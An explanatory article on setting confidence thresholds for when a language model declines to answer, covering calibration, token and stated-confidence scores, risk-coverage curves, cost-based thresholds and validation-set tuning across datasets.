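# Setting a Confidence Threshold for LLM Refusal, and What Happens When the Domain Changes

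## Refusal, confidence and thresholds

Confidence-based refusal makes a large language model decline questions it would probably get wrong. The system gives each answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. If the score reaches a threshold, the system shows the answer. Otherwise it replies with something like "I don't know". Developers usually choose the threshold using questions whose correct answers they already have. Those questions tend to come from a single source, while users' questions can come from anywhere. Threshold transfer means applying the same threshold to new kinds of question. This can make the system refuse questions it would have answered correctly, or show wrong answers.

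### Why a model answers when it does not know

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one to add to the text. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. Even if the question concerns a fact that the model never learned, some token still has the highest probability, so the model still produces an answer. The probabilities may have been low, but the reader of the answer does not see them.

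The model could write "I don't know", but training gives it little push to do so. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, point out that the main training stages teach a model to reproduce the text in front of it and hardly ever to admit ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add that most evaluations reward guessing. If a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise the model's score but can't lower it.

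The resulting errors are common. Chen and colleagues tested Llama2-Chat-7B, a small and now old model from Meta, on 2,000 questions from each of several datasets. It correctly answered 45.2% of the trivia questions from TriviaQA and 16.6% of the questions from Natural Questions, which are queries people typed into Google.

### Other reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with being wrong. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, put the reasons into one rule. For a query x and a candidate answer y, the system refuses if

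a(x) < θ_a, or c(x, y) < θ_c, or h(x, y) < θ_h,

where a measures whether the query has an answer at all, c is the model's confidence in its answer, and h measures whether query and answer fit human values. Each test has its own threshold θ. Threshold transfer, as researchers have studied it for factual questions, concerns the confidence test.

The values test covers harmful requests. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to explain it accurately, so a correctness score doesn't help decide whether to refuse. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of refusals in training data, mainly distinguishes between refusals because the model cannot answer and refusals because it should not. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that the two kinds produce similar-looking responses, although researchers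 have mostly studied them separately.

Unanswerable questions are easy to confuse with questions a model should refuse because it would probably get them wrong. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, which nobody could answer without knowing the dog's weight. Their benchmark collects over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises and questions about events after the model's training, and the 20 models they tested often answered anyway. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, explain that no system or person can answer an unanswerable question, whereas confidence-based refusal should catch the questions that a particular model would get wrong. With confidence-based refusal, one model may therefore need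 to refuse a question that another should answer.

The literature does not always label refusals according to this distinction. The "knowledge-based" refusals that Son and colleagues study come from prompts about fictional or otherwise unsupported things, so they are closer to the example of the dog's dose than to a hard trivia question. In the question-answering datasets used for threshold transfer, questions normally have a reference answer, so refusing is right only when the model would have answered incorrectly.

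### From score to decision

In the system Kamath and colleagues describe, the model outputs an answer ŷ and a confidence c. Given a threshold γ, the system answers if c ≥ γ and refuses otherwise.

A model's confidence in an answer can be calculated from its token probabilities. Chen and colleagues compare three ways of reducing these to one score: the probability of the first token, the lowest probability of any token, and the product of all the probabilities. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The first-token score is 0.9, the minimum is 0.6, and the product is about 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would show this answer under either of the first two scores but withhold it under the product. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for a particular score.

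In another approach, the model grades its own answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The model first writes a short candidate answer. A second prompt gives it the question and the candidate, and the researchers measure how much higher the model scores the token "True" than the token "False". They convert that difference into an estimated probability that the candidate is correct. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system releases the candidate; otherwise it returns "IDK".

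In both cases the model that writes the answers is unchanged, and the refusal happens outside it. This makes measurement easier, because the candidate answer exists even if the user never sees it.

### The four outcomes and the basic measures

To judge a refusal, we need to know what the model would have answered. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines "knowing" as the ability to give the correct answer. It studies models that refuse in their own words, so the refused questions have to be run again with instructions not to refuse. A threshold system doesn't need a second run, because the answers it withheld can be graded directly.

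Here, a question is known if the model's answer to it is correct, and unknown if the answer is wrong. The system can answer or refuse either kind of question, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented figures for a test of 1,000 questions.

| | Answered | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Unknown | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

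The 100 known questions in the refused column are cases of over-refusal, and the 120 unknown questions in the answered column are cases of overconfidence. All the usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Base accuracy is the share of all questions that are known, 400/1,000 or 40%. A system that never refused would have this accuracy.
- Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, 420/1,000 or 42%. The refusal rate is the remainder, 58%.
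- Accuracy on answered questions is 300/420, about 71%. The other 29% is the selective risk.
- K_aware is the share of known questions that the system answers, 300/400 or 75%.
- U_aware is the share of unknown questions that it refuses, 480/600 or 80%.
- S_aware is the average of K_aware and U_aware, here 77.5%.

Names for the same metric vary between papers. Wen and colleagues, in their survey, call accuracy on answered questions "reliable accuracy", while Pan and colleagues call it "correct given attempted".

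None of these figures is enough on its own. A system can reach a very high accuracy on answered questions by answering almost nothing, and if it refuses everything, that accuracy is undefined because the denominator is zero. S_aware does not reward this. A system that always answers has a K_aware of 100% and a U_aware of 0%, one that always refuses has the reverse, and both have an S_aware of 50%. However, S_aware gives known and unknown questions equal weight regardless of how many there are of each. For Llama2-Chat-7B on Natural Questions, where about one question in six is known, wrongly refusing one known question lowers S_aware about five times as much as wrongly answering one unknown question. Users may weigh these two errors differently.

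Coverage and accuracy on answered questions also depend on how hard the questions are, while K_aware and U_aware don't necessarily. If K_aware stays at 75% and U_aware at 80%, but the model knows only 200 of the 1,000 questions, the system answers 150 known and 160 unknown questions. Its accuracy on answered questions drops from 71% to 48%. When this accuracy falls on a new dataset, the first thing to check is the model's base accuracy there.

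The published numbers depend on how successes are counted and how answers are graded. Chen and colleagues, who report K_aware, U_aware and S_aware, sort questions by whether the original model answered them correctly. In U_aware, they count a correct answer to an "unknown" question as a success. This can happen when further training or a different prompt changes the model's answers. It cannot happen with a plain threshold on fixed answers, so in that case their definition agrees with the one above. They mark an answer correct only if it matches a reference answer. Terven and colleagues, who grade the same way, warn that the reference list may omit valid answers. Some "unknown" questions are therefore ones the model answered correctly in unexpected words.

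### The risk-coverage curve

The table describes one threshold. A lower one lets through more answers, both right and wrong, perhaps 360 of the known questions and 270 of the unknown, for a coverage of 63% and a selective risk of 43%. A higher one might leave only 180 known and 30 unknown, for a coverage of 21% and a risk of 14%. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. At full coverage, the risk is 60% in this example, which is one minus the base accuracy. Risk usually falls as the threshold rises, though not at every step, because the next answer to drop out may be correct.

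The shape of the curve depends on how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Kamath and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and one other dataset, and averaged the results over several choices of the second dataset. With the model's own probability as the score, the system could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy, or 21% at 90% accuracy. A perfect ranking would have allowed 75% and 67%. The base accuracy works out at about 60%, and a perfect score would put all the correct answers first. The system could then add wrong answers until they made up a fifth of the total, which happens at 60/0.8 = 75% coverage. The gap between 48% and 75% comes from errors in the ranking, so changing the threshold cannot close it.

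Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which averages the risk over all thresholds. This is a fair way to compare scores but a poor guide to threshold transfer, because a working system uses only one threshold. A score can have a good curve on a new dataset even if the threshold from the old dataset gives uselessly low coverage there, such as 3%.

### From the reject option to language models

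The idea of refusing when confidence is low is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the machine reading of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. When worn print or electrical noise made a character doubtful, the machine could reject it instead of naming it. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. He also considered fixing the rejection rate and minimising the remaining errors. In 1970 he published a rule that rejects whenever the best guess is not probable enough, given the losses involved. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, showed how the option to reject changes the theoretical bounds on a classifier's error.

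Chow assumed that the designer knew the probabilities involved, but later work had to learn from examples. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) pairs a classifier with a selection function that accepts or rejects each input, defines coverage and risk for the pair, and studies which combinations of coverage and risk a learner can reach. In the noise-free setting it analyses, the best rule for avoiding all errors rejects an input whenever any two classifiers that fit the training data disagree about it. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that thresholding a confidence score, "the commonly used heuristic", does not produce this rule. Thresholds are still popular because they take little computation and need only the score.

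Two aims have coexisted since Chow, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) separates them. The first is to assign penalties to errors and rejections and minimise the total. The second is to set a limit on the selective risk and maximise coverage within it. These aims can lead to different thresholds on the same data.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to reject an input. The input may be ambiguous, lying in a region where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, or it may be novel, too unlike the training data. A confidence threshold deals with novelty only to the extent that the score drops on unfamiliar inputs, and a change of domain tests whether it does. Kamath and colleagues studied this problem for question answering in 2020 and, as far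 as they knew, were the first in language processing to do so. Their system picked its answer from a passage supplied with the question. A chatbot composes its answer freely, often without a passage, so there may be several correct wordings and no obvious single probability to use as the score.

### What counts as a domain

Most experiments on threshold transfer treat a dataset as a domain, although the word ordinarily means a subject such as medicine or law. Kamath and colleagues say in a footnote that they take different datasets to represent different domains. Chen and colleagues call TriviaQA in-domain because they trained on its questions, and they call Natural Questions and PopQA (short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure) out-of-domain because they used neither in training. Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*,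 use the word differently, sorting domains into well-represented and under-represented ones.

Treating a dataset as a domain is practical because datasets come with reference answers, but it is imprecise. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA all consist of questions about short, general facts, and their subjects overlap. TriviaQA also covers many subjects, so a threshold that suits the whole dataset may not suit its chemistry questions.

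Datasets differ in more than subject. The six that Kamath and colleagues used draw their passages from Wikipedia, news stories or web snippets. For some, writers composed questions from a passage, and for others, compilers searched for passages to fit existing questions. Difficulty also varies, as the fall from 45.2% to 16.6% for Llama2-Chat-7B shows, and the completeness of the reference answers may vary too. If a threshold from TriviaQA fails on Natural Questions, any of these differences could be responsible, and the headline numbers alone are not enough to identify which. Success is just as hard to generalise. A threshold that holds up between two sets of general-knowledge questions has been tested on new wording and a new level of difficulty, but not on contracts or patients' notes.

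## Why a probability score needs a tuned threshold

Developers can calculate the right threshold without labelled questions only if they have decided how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal, and their confidence score is a true probability that the answer is correct. They would then have no tuned threshold to transfer to a new domain. Developers can decide how to weigh wrong answers against refusals, but the scores that language models supply are rarely true probabilities.

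### A threshold from costs alone

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, showing it earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

A refusal earns 0, so showing the answer is better when p(1 + L) is greater than L, that is, when

p > L/(1 + L).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, the threshold is 0.5 for L = 1 and 0.75 for L = 3. At a probability of 0.75, there are on average three correct answers for every wrong one, so the 3 points gained offset the 3 lost. This is Chow's 1970 rule expressed in points. Setting the threshold requires no data, and it is the same whether the questions are about chemistry or football.

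Some papers work backwards from the threshold to the penalty for a wrong answer. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty at t/(1 − t) for a threshold t, which makes answering worthwhile when p is at least t. For a threshold τ, Terven and colleagues award 1 − τ for a correct answer and deduct τ for a wrong one, which has the same effect. Choosing a threshold of 0.85 therefore implies that a wrong answer does between five and six times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

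The score only needs to be calibrated, so that 75% of the answers scored 0.75 are correct, 90% of those scored 0.9, and so on. It doesn't have to be exactly right for every question. If the score is calibrated and L = 3, each group of answers scored above 0.75 produces a net gain on average and each group below it produces a net loss, so no other threshold on that score would do better.

Terven and colleagues applied the rule to Qwen3-14B's self-grading score, which lies between 0 and 1 but isn't a reliable probability of being correct. On 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaging over the thresholds 0.65 and 0.85, the system answered 71.0% of the questions, and 35.7% of the answers it showed were wrong. The average payoff was −0.075 per question, compared with 0 for refusing everything. The researchers then used 500 other labelled TriviaQA questions to convert the score into a better estimate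 of the probability of being correct. With the same two thresholds, the system answered 20.2% of the questions, 23.0% of the answers it showed were wrong, and the average payoff rose to +0.024. The conversion changed the score values but not the candidate answers or their ranking.

### What the token scores measure

Chen and colleagues call their three token scores Min-Prob (the lowest token probability), Fst-Prob (the first token's probability) and Prod-Prob (the product of the token probabilities). Researchers still use all three as baselines, for instance in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026).

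The scores can lead to different decisions even when the model gives every token the same probability. For four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, Min-Prob and Fst-Prob are both 0.9, while Prod-Prob is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With a threshold of 0.7, the system refuses only if it uses Prod-Prob.

Prod-Prob has the clearest meaning of the three. It is the probability that the model would generate the answer's exact sequence of tokens if it sampled each one from its own probabilities. Fst-Prob is the probability of the first token, and Min-Prob measures how uncertain the model was at its least certain step.

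Multiple-choice questions allow a simpler score, because a single letter can carry the whole answer. For each token v in its vocabulary, the model computes a number called a logit, z(v). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σᵥ exp(z(v)).

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, find the answer letter in the model's response and record its probability. They use greedy decoding, so they call this the maximum softmax probability.

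### Why these are not probabilities of being correct

A token probability describes what text the model is likely to write. This is related to whether the answer is correct, but several factors weaken the relationship.

One fact usually has many wordings. Asked which US president resigned, a model might give "Richard Nixon" a probability of 0.5, "Nixon" 0.3 and "President Nixon" 0.15. It puts 95% of its probability on the correct man, yet the Prod-Prob of its answer is 0.5. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have had only the initial training on text, are well calibrated when answers with the same meaning count as one answer. The probability of a single wording isn't necessarily well calibrated. Fst-Prob can instead be too high. If a model splits its probability between John Adams and John Quincy Adams, the first token is "John" either way,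 so the score is high even if the model picks the wrong Adams.

Prod-Prob also falls with length. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.60, and two tokens at 0.8 each give 0.64, so the longer answer scores lower even though each of its tokens has a higher probability. A threshold tuned on one-word answers would reject many answers that are full names or titles. Min-Prob is less sensitive to length, but a longer answer still has more tokens that could have a low probability.

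Even when an answer has only one short wording, a model can be confident and wrong because the text it learned from was wrong. Terven and colleagues point to TruthfulQA, a dataset on which models repeat familiar human misconceptions. If a false claim is common in the training text, we should expect the model to give it a high probability.

Calibration also depends on post-training, in which developers train the base model further to follow instructions and write responses that people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and that post-training makes their calibration worse even when it improves their accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained further on example responses were fairly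 well calibrated, but a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, was significantly miscalibrated. The proposed explanation is that the first two kinds of training use a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, while preference training uses a loss without this property.

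Post-training can also make Fst-Prob less informative. Chat models often open with a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure", and Fst-Prob then measures the probability of that word rather than the model's confidence in its answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which chat models' first-token probabilities matched their accuracy poorly. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions and found that rewording a question changed the chat model's answers more than the base model's.

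In the mathematics experiments of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately but underconfident when they could reason first. A developer who turns on reasoning may therefore need a new threshold, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

### Calibration and ranking

The cost formula can't be used with an uncalibrated score, but the score may still be useful for refusal. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model that always scores its correct answers 0.9 and its wrong answers 0.8. The score is badly calibrated, since none of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, but any threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 would reject every wrong answer and keep every correct one. For L = 3, the formula gives a threshold of 0.75, which would let every wrong answer through.

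A perfectly calibrated score can also fail to separate correct responses from incorrect ones. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives an example with one correct and one incorrect response that have the same confidence. If that confidence is 0.5, calibration is perfect because half of the responses are correct, but no threshold can separate the two.

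Researchers measure calibration and ranking separately. For calibration they often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. For ranking they use the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and both calibration and ranking affect it.

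Tuning a threshold can make up for poor calibration, as these invented figures for an overconfident model show. Wrong answers cost L = 3.

| Score | Answers | Correct | Points if shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 80 − 60 = +20 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 60 | 60 − 120 = −60 |
| 0.78 | 100 | 40 | 40 − 180 = −140 |

The cost formula gives a threshold of 0.75, so the system shows all 300 answers and loses 180 points. A developer with these labels would see that only the top group is worth showing, set the threshold at 0.9 and gain 20 points. This assumes the developer wants to maximize points, and a different objective may lead to a different threshold.

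Tuning works because a threshold uses only the order of the scores. If we squared every score and the threshold, the system would make the same decisions. For the same reason, tuning can't improve a poor ranking. Tuning also assumes that answers with higher scores are more likely to be correct. If the answers scored 0.95 were wrong more often than those scored 0.85, no single threshold would be ideal.

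### Fourteen chat models

Plaut and colleagues tested this on 14 chat models from 2023 and 2024, all long since superseded. Twelve were open models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral, Falcon and Yi, and two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They used questions from five multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (predicting how a described scene continues), MMLU (academic and professional subjects), TruthfulQA and WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to). With two phrasings of the prompt, they collected almost 600,000 responses.

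Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which could easily be chance. The wording and length of the answers can't explain the overconfidence, because each answer was a single letter. From this result and earlier findings on base models, Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is responsible.

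More accurate models were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones by probability, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Falcon 7B answered 29.1% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 51.8%, so its probabilities were almost useless for deciding when to refuse. GPT-4 Turbo had an accuracy of 86.6% and an AUROC of 85.5%. For the ten most accurate models, the score did better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and phrasing.

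Plaut and colleagues then let the system refuse. In one version of the test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 2. With this scoring, a calibrated score would need a threshold of 0.67. They instead drew 20 labelled questions at random and chose, for each model, the threshold that earned the most points on them. They repeated this with 10 questions and with half of all the questions. The table shows points per 100 questions for five of the models, and its last column shows the refusal rate with the threshold chosen from 20 questions.

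| Model | Never refusing | Threshold from 10 | Threshold from 20 | Threshold from half | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −78.5 | −2.8 | −6.6 | 0.0 | 87.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.1 | 4.9 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 26.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.2 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 48.4 | 42.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 27.6 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 9.6% |

Tuning the threshold on twenty labels was enough to turn miscalibrated probabilities into useful refusals for the stronger models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from almost nothing to 27 points, close to its score with thousands of labels. Llama 2 7B's much larger gain means little because its final score was still slightly below 0, the score for refusing everything. Using ten labels was riskier, and Mixtral's resulting threshold was worse than never refusing.

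The same experiment worked with raw logits in place of probabilities. A logit can be any number, so it can't be calibrated and the cost formula doesn't apply to it. With a threshold tuned on 20 questions, Llama 3 70B still scored 42.4 on this measure, compared with 46.5 using probabilities.

How well the score separated right answers from wrong ones varied between datasets, and difficulty doesn't explain all of the variation. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 58.3% on HellaSwag and 59.3% on WinoGrande, while the AUROC was 67.8% on HellaSwag and only 57.9% on WinoGrande. A developer moving from HellaSwag to WinoGrande would see almost the same accuracy but a much less useful score. Plaut and colleagues suspect this is because WinoGrande's questions are meant to trick models.

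### Confidence that the model states

Many companies don't release their models' token probabilities. Developers who use those models can instead ask the model to give its confidence as a number, and much of the recent research is about this stated confidence.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were about spatial reasoning and a quarter required precise calculation. The others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts a model has no way of finding out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model had to give a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that it was correct.

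Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103. Opus was correct 76.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.069, and Gemini was correct 82.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.086. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105 and an ECE of 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with an accuracy of 55.3%, an ECE of 0.344 and a Brier score of 0.367. If it had stated 55.3% confidence for every answer, its Brier score would have been about 0.247.

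ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the Brier score of someone who guesses at random and states 25%. That comparison is less damning than it sounds. A model with 67.3% accuracy that always stated 67.3% would score about 0.220, also worse than the random guesser. Claude Opus 4.1 had that accuracy and scored 0.191, so its stated confidence did carry some information about individual answers.

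When setting a threshold, the direction of a model's errors matters more than its ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. A fixed threshold of 0.75 would tend to make a system built on Opus refuse too much and one built on Flash-Lite refuse too little. The prompt may also have affected the numbers, because it defined 25 as a random guess. On the unknowable questions, the models mostly stated 25%, even though they guessed correctly far more often than that.

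Good calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee it on another. Wu and colleagues asked 12 models for their confidence on MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions with free-form answers) and problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The larger models had an ECE close to zero on MedQA, but on SimpleQA every model was overconfident, with ECEs from 49.0% to 84.2%. The models in Wu's study are mostly older than the best ones in *Confidence Bench*, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but not the difference between MedQA and SimpleQA, since the same models answered both. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used SimpleQA's confidence prompt and likewise found that models from several families gave high confidence to wrong answers. When a model answered that it didn't know, its confidence was almost always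 near zero, so the score added little information.

The scale of stated confidence also depends on how and when the model is asked. Wu and colleagues had models list three candidate answers with a probability for each, and took the most probable one. Overconfidence fell considerably, although accuracy and ranking hardly changed. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its confidence on mathematics problems before and after solving them. Its AUROC was 0.500 (chance) before and 0.791 after. For factual recall, asking afterwards generally helped less. A threshold on stated confidence is therefore specific to the prompt as well as the model.

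*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that the models it tested used only a handful of distinct probabilities when they had no further training for the task. If nearly all of a model's answers come with a probability of 90%, 95% or 100%, a developer has only a few thresholds to choose from, and moving from one to the next can change whether the model gives or refuses a large share of its answers.

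### Whether a repaired score still needs tuning

An alternative to tuning the threshold is to repair the score. If the scores were calibrated, the cost formula would apply again and the developer could calculate the threshold. The most common repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number τ, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

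With only two options, scaling at τ = 2 turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.75. For L = 3, a developer would then show answers that score above 0.75 on the new scale, which are exactly the answers that scored above 0.9 on the old one. Scaling therefore has the same effect as raising the threshold on the old scale from 0.75 to 0.9. With more options, scaling can also slightly change the order of answers ranked by score. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 if a single alternative holds the remaining 0.1, but 0.68 if two alternatives hold 0.05 each.

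The value of τ is normally chosen using labelled data. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) choose the τ that makes the scaled probabilities fit the correct answers in a held-out set. They then use the same set to tune a threshold on the scaled score. For ChatGPT, they compared this with tuning a threshold on the unscaled probabilities. Once the threshold is tuned, scaling usually adds little. The share of correct decisions, counting both correct answers shown and wrong answers withheld, was 71.6% with scaling and 71.5% without it on MMLU, and 59.5% with scaling and 59.9% without it on HellaSwag. The largest gain among the four datasets was on a set of knowledge crosswords, where scaling raised the share from 58.7% to 61.9%.

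Stated confidence also needs a tuned threshold. Feng and colleagues set one on the same held-out set, and Chen and colleagues searched for one on their training questions. With the threshold Chen and colleagues tuned, Llama2-Chat-7B answered only 14.3% of the TriviaQA questions it knew, for an S_aware of 55.1%, compared with 75.3% for Prod-Prob. The larger Llama2-Chat-13B did better, with 64.4% compared with 70.7% for Prod-Prob. *I-CALM* (2026) sets the cut-off for one of its baselines without labels, by ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the top ones until coverage matches that of another method. This also uses only the order of the confidence scores.

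The objection has some force for the best recent models. If a model's stated confidence is within a few points of its accuracy, as with Claude Opus 4.6 on the 200 questions of *Confidence Bench*, the cost formula may give a good enough threshold. But developers need labelled questions to check whether this holds for their own domain, and they could use those same labels to tune the threshold.

A tuned threshold suits one cost of error, so a hospital and a quiz app using the same model would each need their own. Recalibration's one real advantage is that both can use the same fitted scale, each putting its own L into the formula. However, how well the score ranks answers limits this gain. After Terven and colleagues recalibrated their score, a threshold of 0.65 gave 40.2% coverage on TriviaQA. At 0.85, the system answered only two of 2,000 questions.

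Wu and colleagues saw something similar with isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits an increasing curve from stated confidence to the share of correct answers. On SimpleQA, it cut the ECE from between 60% and 90% to a few per cent in most cases. They also averaged the payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1, each with its matching penalty. A system that always refuses scores 0 on this measure, and recalibration raised Llama 3.3 70B from −2.97 to 0.02. Recalibration stopped the losses from overconfident answers, but hardly any answers were then worth showing. Relatively small validation sets brought most of the benefit, though they add that the benefit in practice depends on how well the validation set reflects the questions the system will face. A curve or temperature fitted on one domain therefore has to transfer to the next, just as a threshold does.

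## Choosing the threshold on a validation set

To tune a threshold, a developer runs the model on labelled questions and picks the threshold that would have worked best on them. The developer has to decide what "best" means, and two reasonable definitions can give thresholds as far apart as 0.52 and 0.90 on the same ten questions. With enough labels, the developer can also certify a limit on the error rate, but only for new questions from the same source as the labelled ones.

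### The procedure

1. Set aside labelled questions that play no part in the final test. These are the validation set.
2. Run the model on all of them, with the prompt and decoding settings of the finished system, and don't let it refuse.
3. Grade each answer as right or wrong and compute its confidence score.
4. Sort the answers by score.
5. At each candidate threshold, count the right and wrong answers that score at or above it, and calculate the chosen objective from these counts.
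6. Keep the threshold with the best value and apply it, unchanged, to new questions.

The model answers each question only once, so trying a thousand thresholds takes no more model runs than trying one. All thresholds between two neighbouring scores give the same decisions on the validation set, so the developer only needs to try the scores themselves.

The steps are the same for any score. Feng and colleagues applied them to probabilities, stated confidence and self-consistency. To measure self-consistency, they have the model reason through a question several times and calculate the share of runs that end in the most common answer.

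### Ten questions and five objectives

The table shows an invented validation set of ten questions, sorted by score. Each row gives the results of setting the threshold to that row's score. A refusal error is a right answer that the system withholds or a wrong answer that it shows.

| Score | Answer | Right shown | Wrong shown | Refusal errors | Accuracy on answered | S_aware | Points (L = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
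| 0.97 | right | 1 | 0 | 6 | 100% | 57.1% | 1 |
| 0.94 | right | 2 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 64.3% | 2 |
| 0.90 | right | 3 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 71.4% | 3 |
| 0.86 | wrong | 3 | 1 | 5 | 75.0% | 54.8% | 0 |
| 0.80 | right | 4 | 1 | 4 | 80.0% | 61.9% | 1 |
| 0.71 | right | 5 | 1 | 3 | 83.3% | 69.0% | 2 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 5 | 2 | 4 | 71.4% | 52.4% | −1 |
| 0.55 | right | 6 | 2 | 3 | 75.0% | 59.5% | 0 |
| 0.52 | right | 7 | 2 | 2 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 1 |
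| 0.20 | wrong | 7 | 3 | 3 | 70.0% | 50.0% | −2 |

Let r and w be the numbers of right and wrong answers shown, K and U the numbers of known and unknown questions (here 7 and 3), and n the total. The common objectives are then:

| Objective | Formula | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest refusal errors | minimise (K − r) + w | 0.52 |
| Highest S_aware | maximise ½[r/K + (U − w)/U] | 0.90 |
| Best score with a penalty of L | maximise r − L·w | 0.90 for L = 3 |
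| Most coverage at a required accuracy a | maximise r + w, with r/(r + w) ≥ a | 0.71 for a = 80% |
| Fixed refusal rate q | choose the threshold where (r + w)/n = 1 − q | 0.71 for q = 40% |

Feng and colleagues minimise refusal errors. This is the same as using a penalty of 1, because (K − r) + w is smallest when r − w is largest. Maximising S_aware is the same as using a penalty of K/U, which is 7/3 in this example, because its formula rearranges to ½ + [r − (K/U)·w]/(2K).

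If we put L = K/U into the formula L/(1 + L), we get K/(K + U), which is the base accuracy. The best threshold can therefore differ between datasets even when the score is perfectly calibrated. For Llama2-Chat-7B, the threshold that maximises S_aware would be about 0.45 on TriviaQA and 0.17 on Natural Questions.

Minimising refusal errors has a different weakness. On hard datasets, it can lead to a threshold at which the system answers almost nothing. If a model knows the answers to only 16.6% of the questions, a system that refuses all of them makes the right decision 83.4% of the time.

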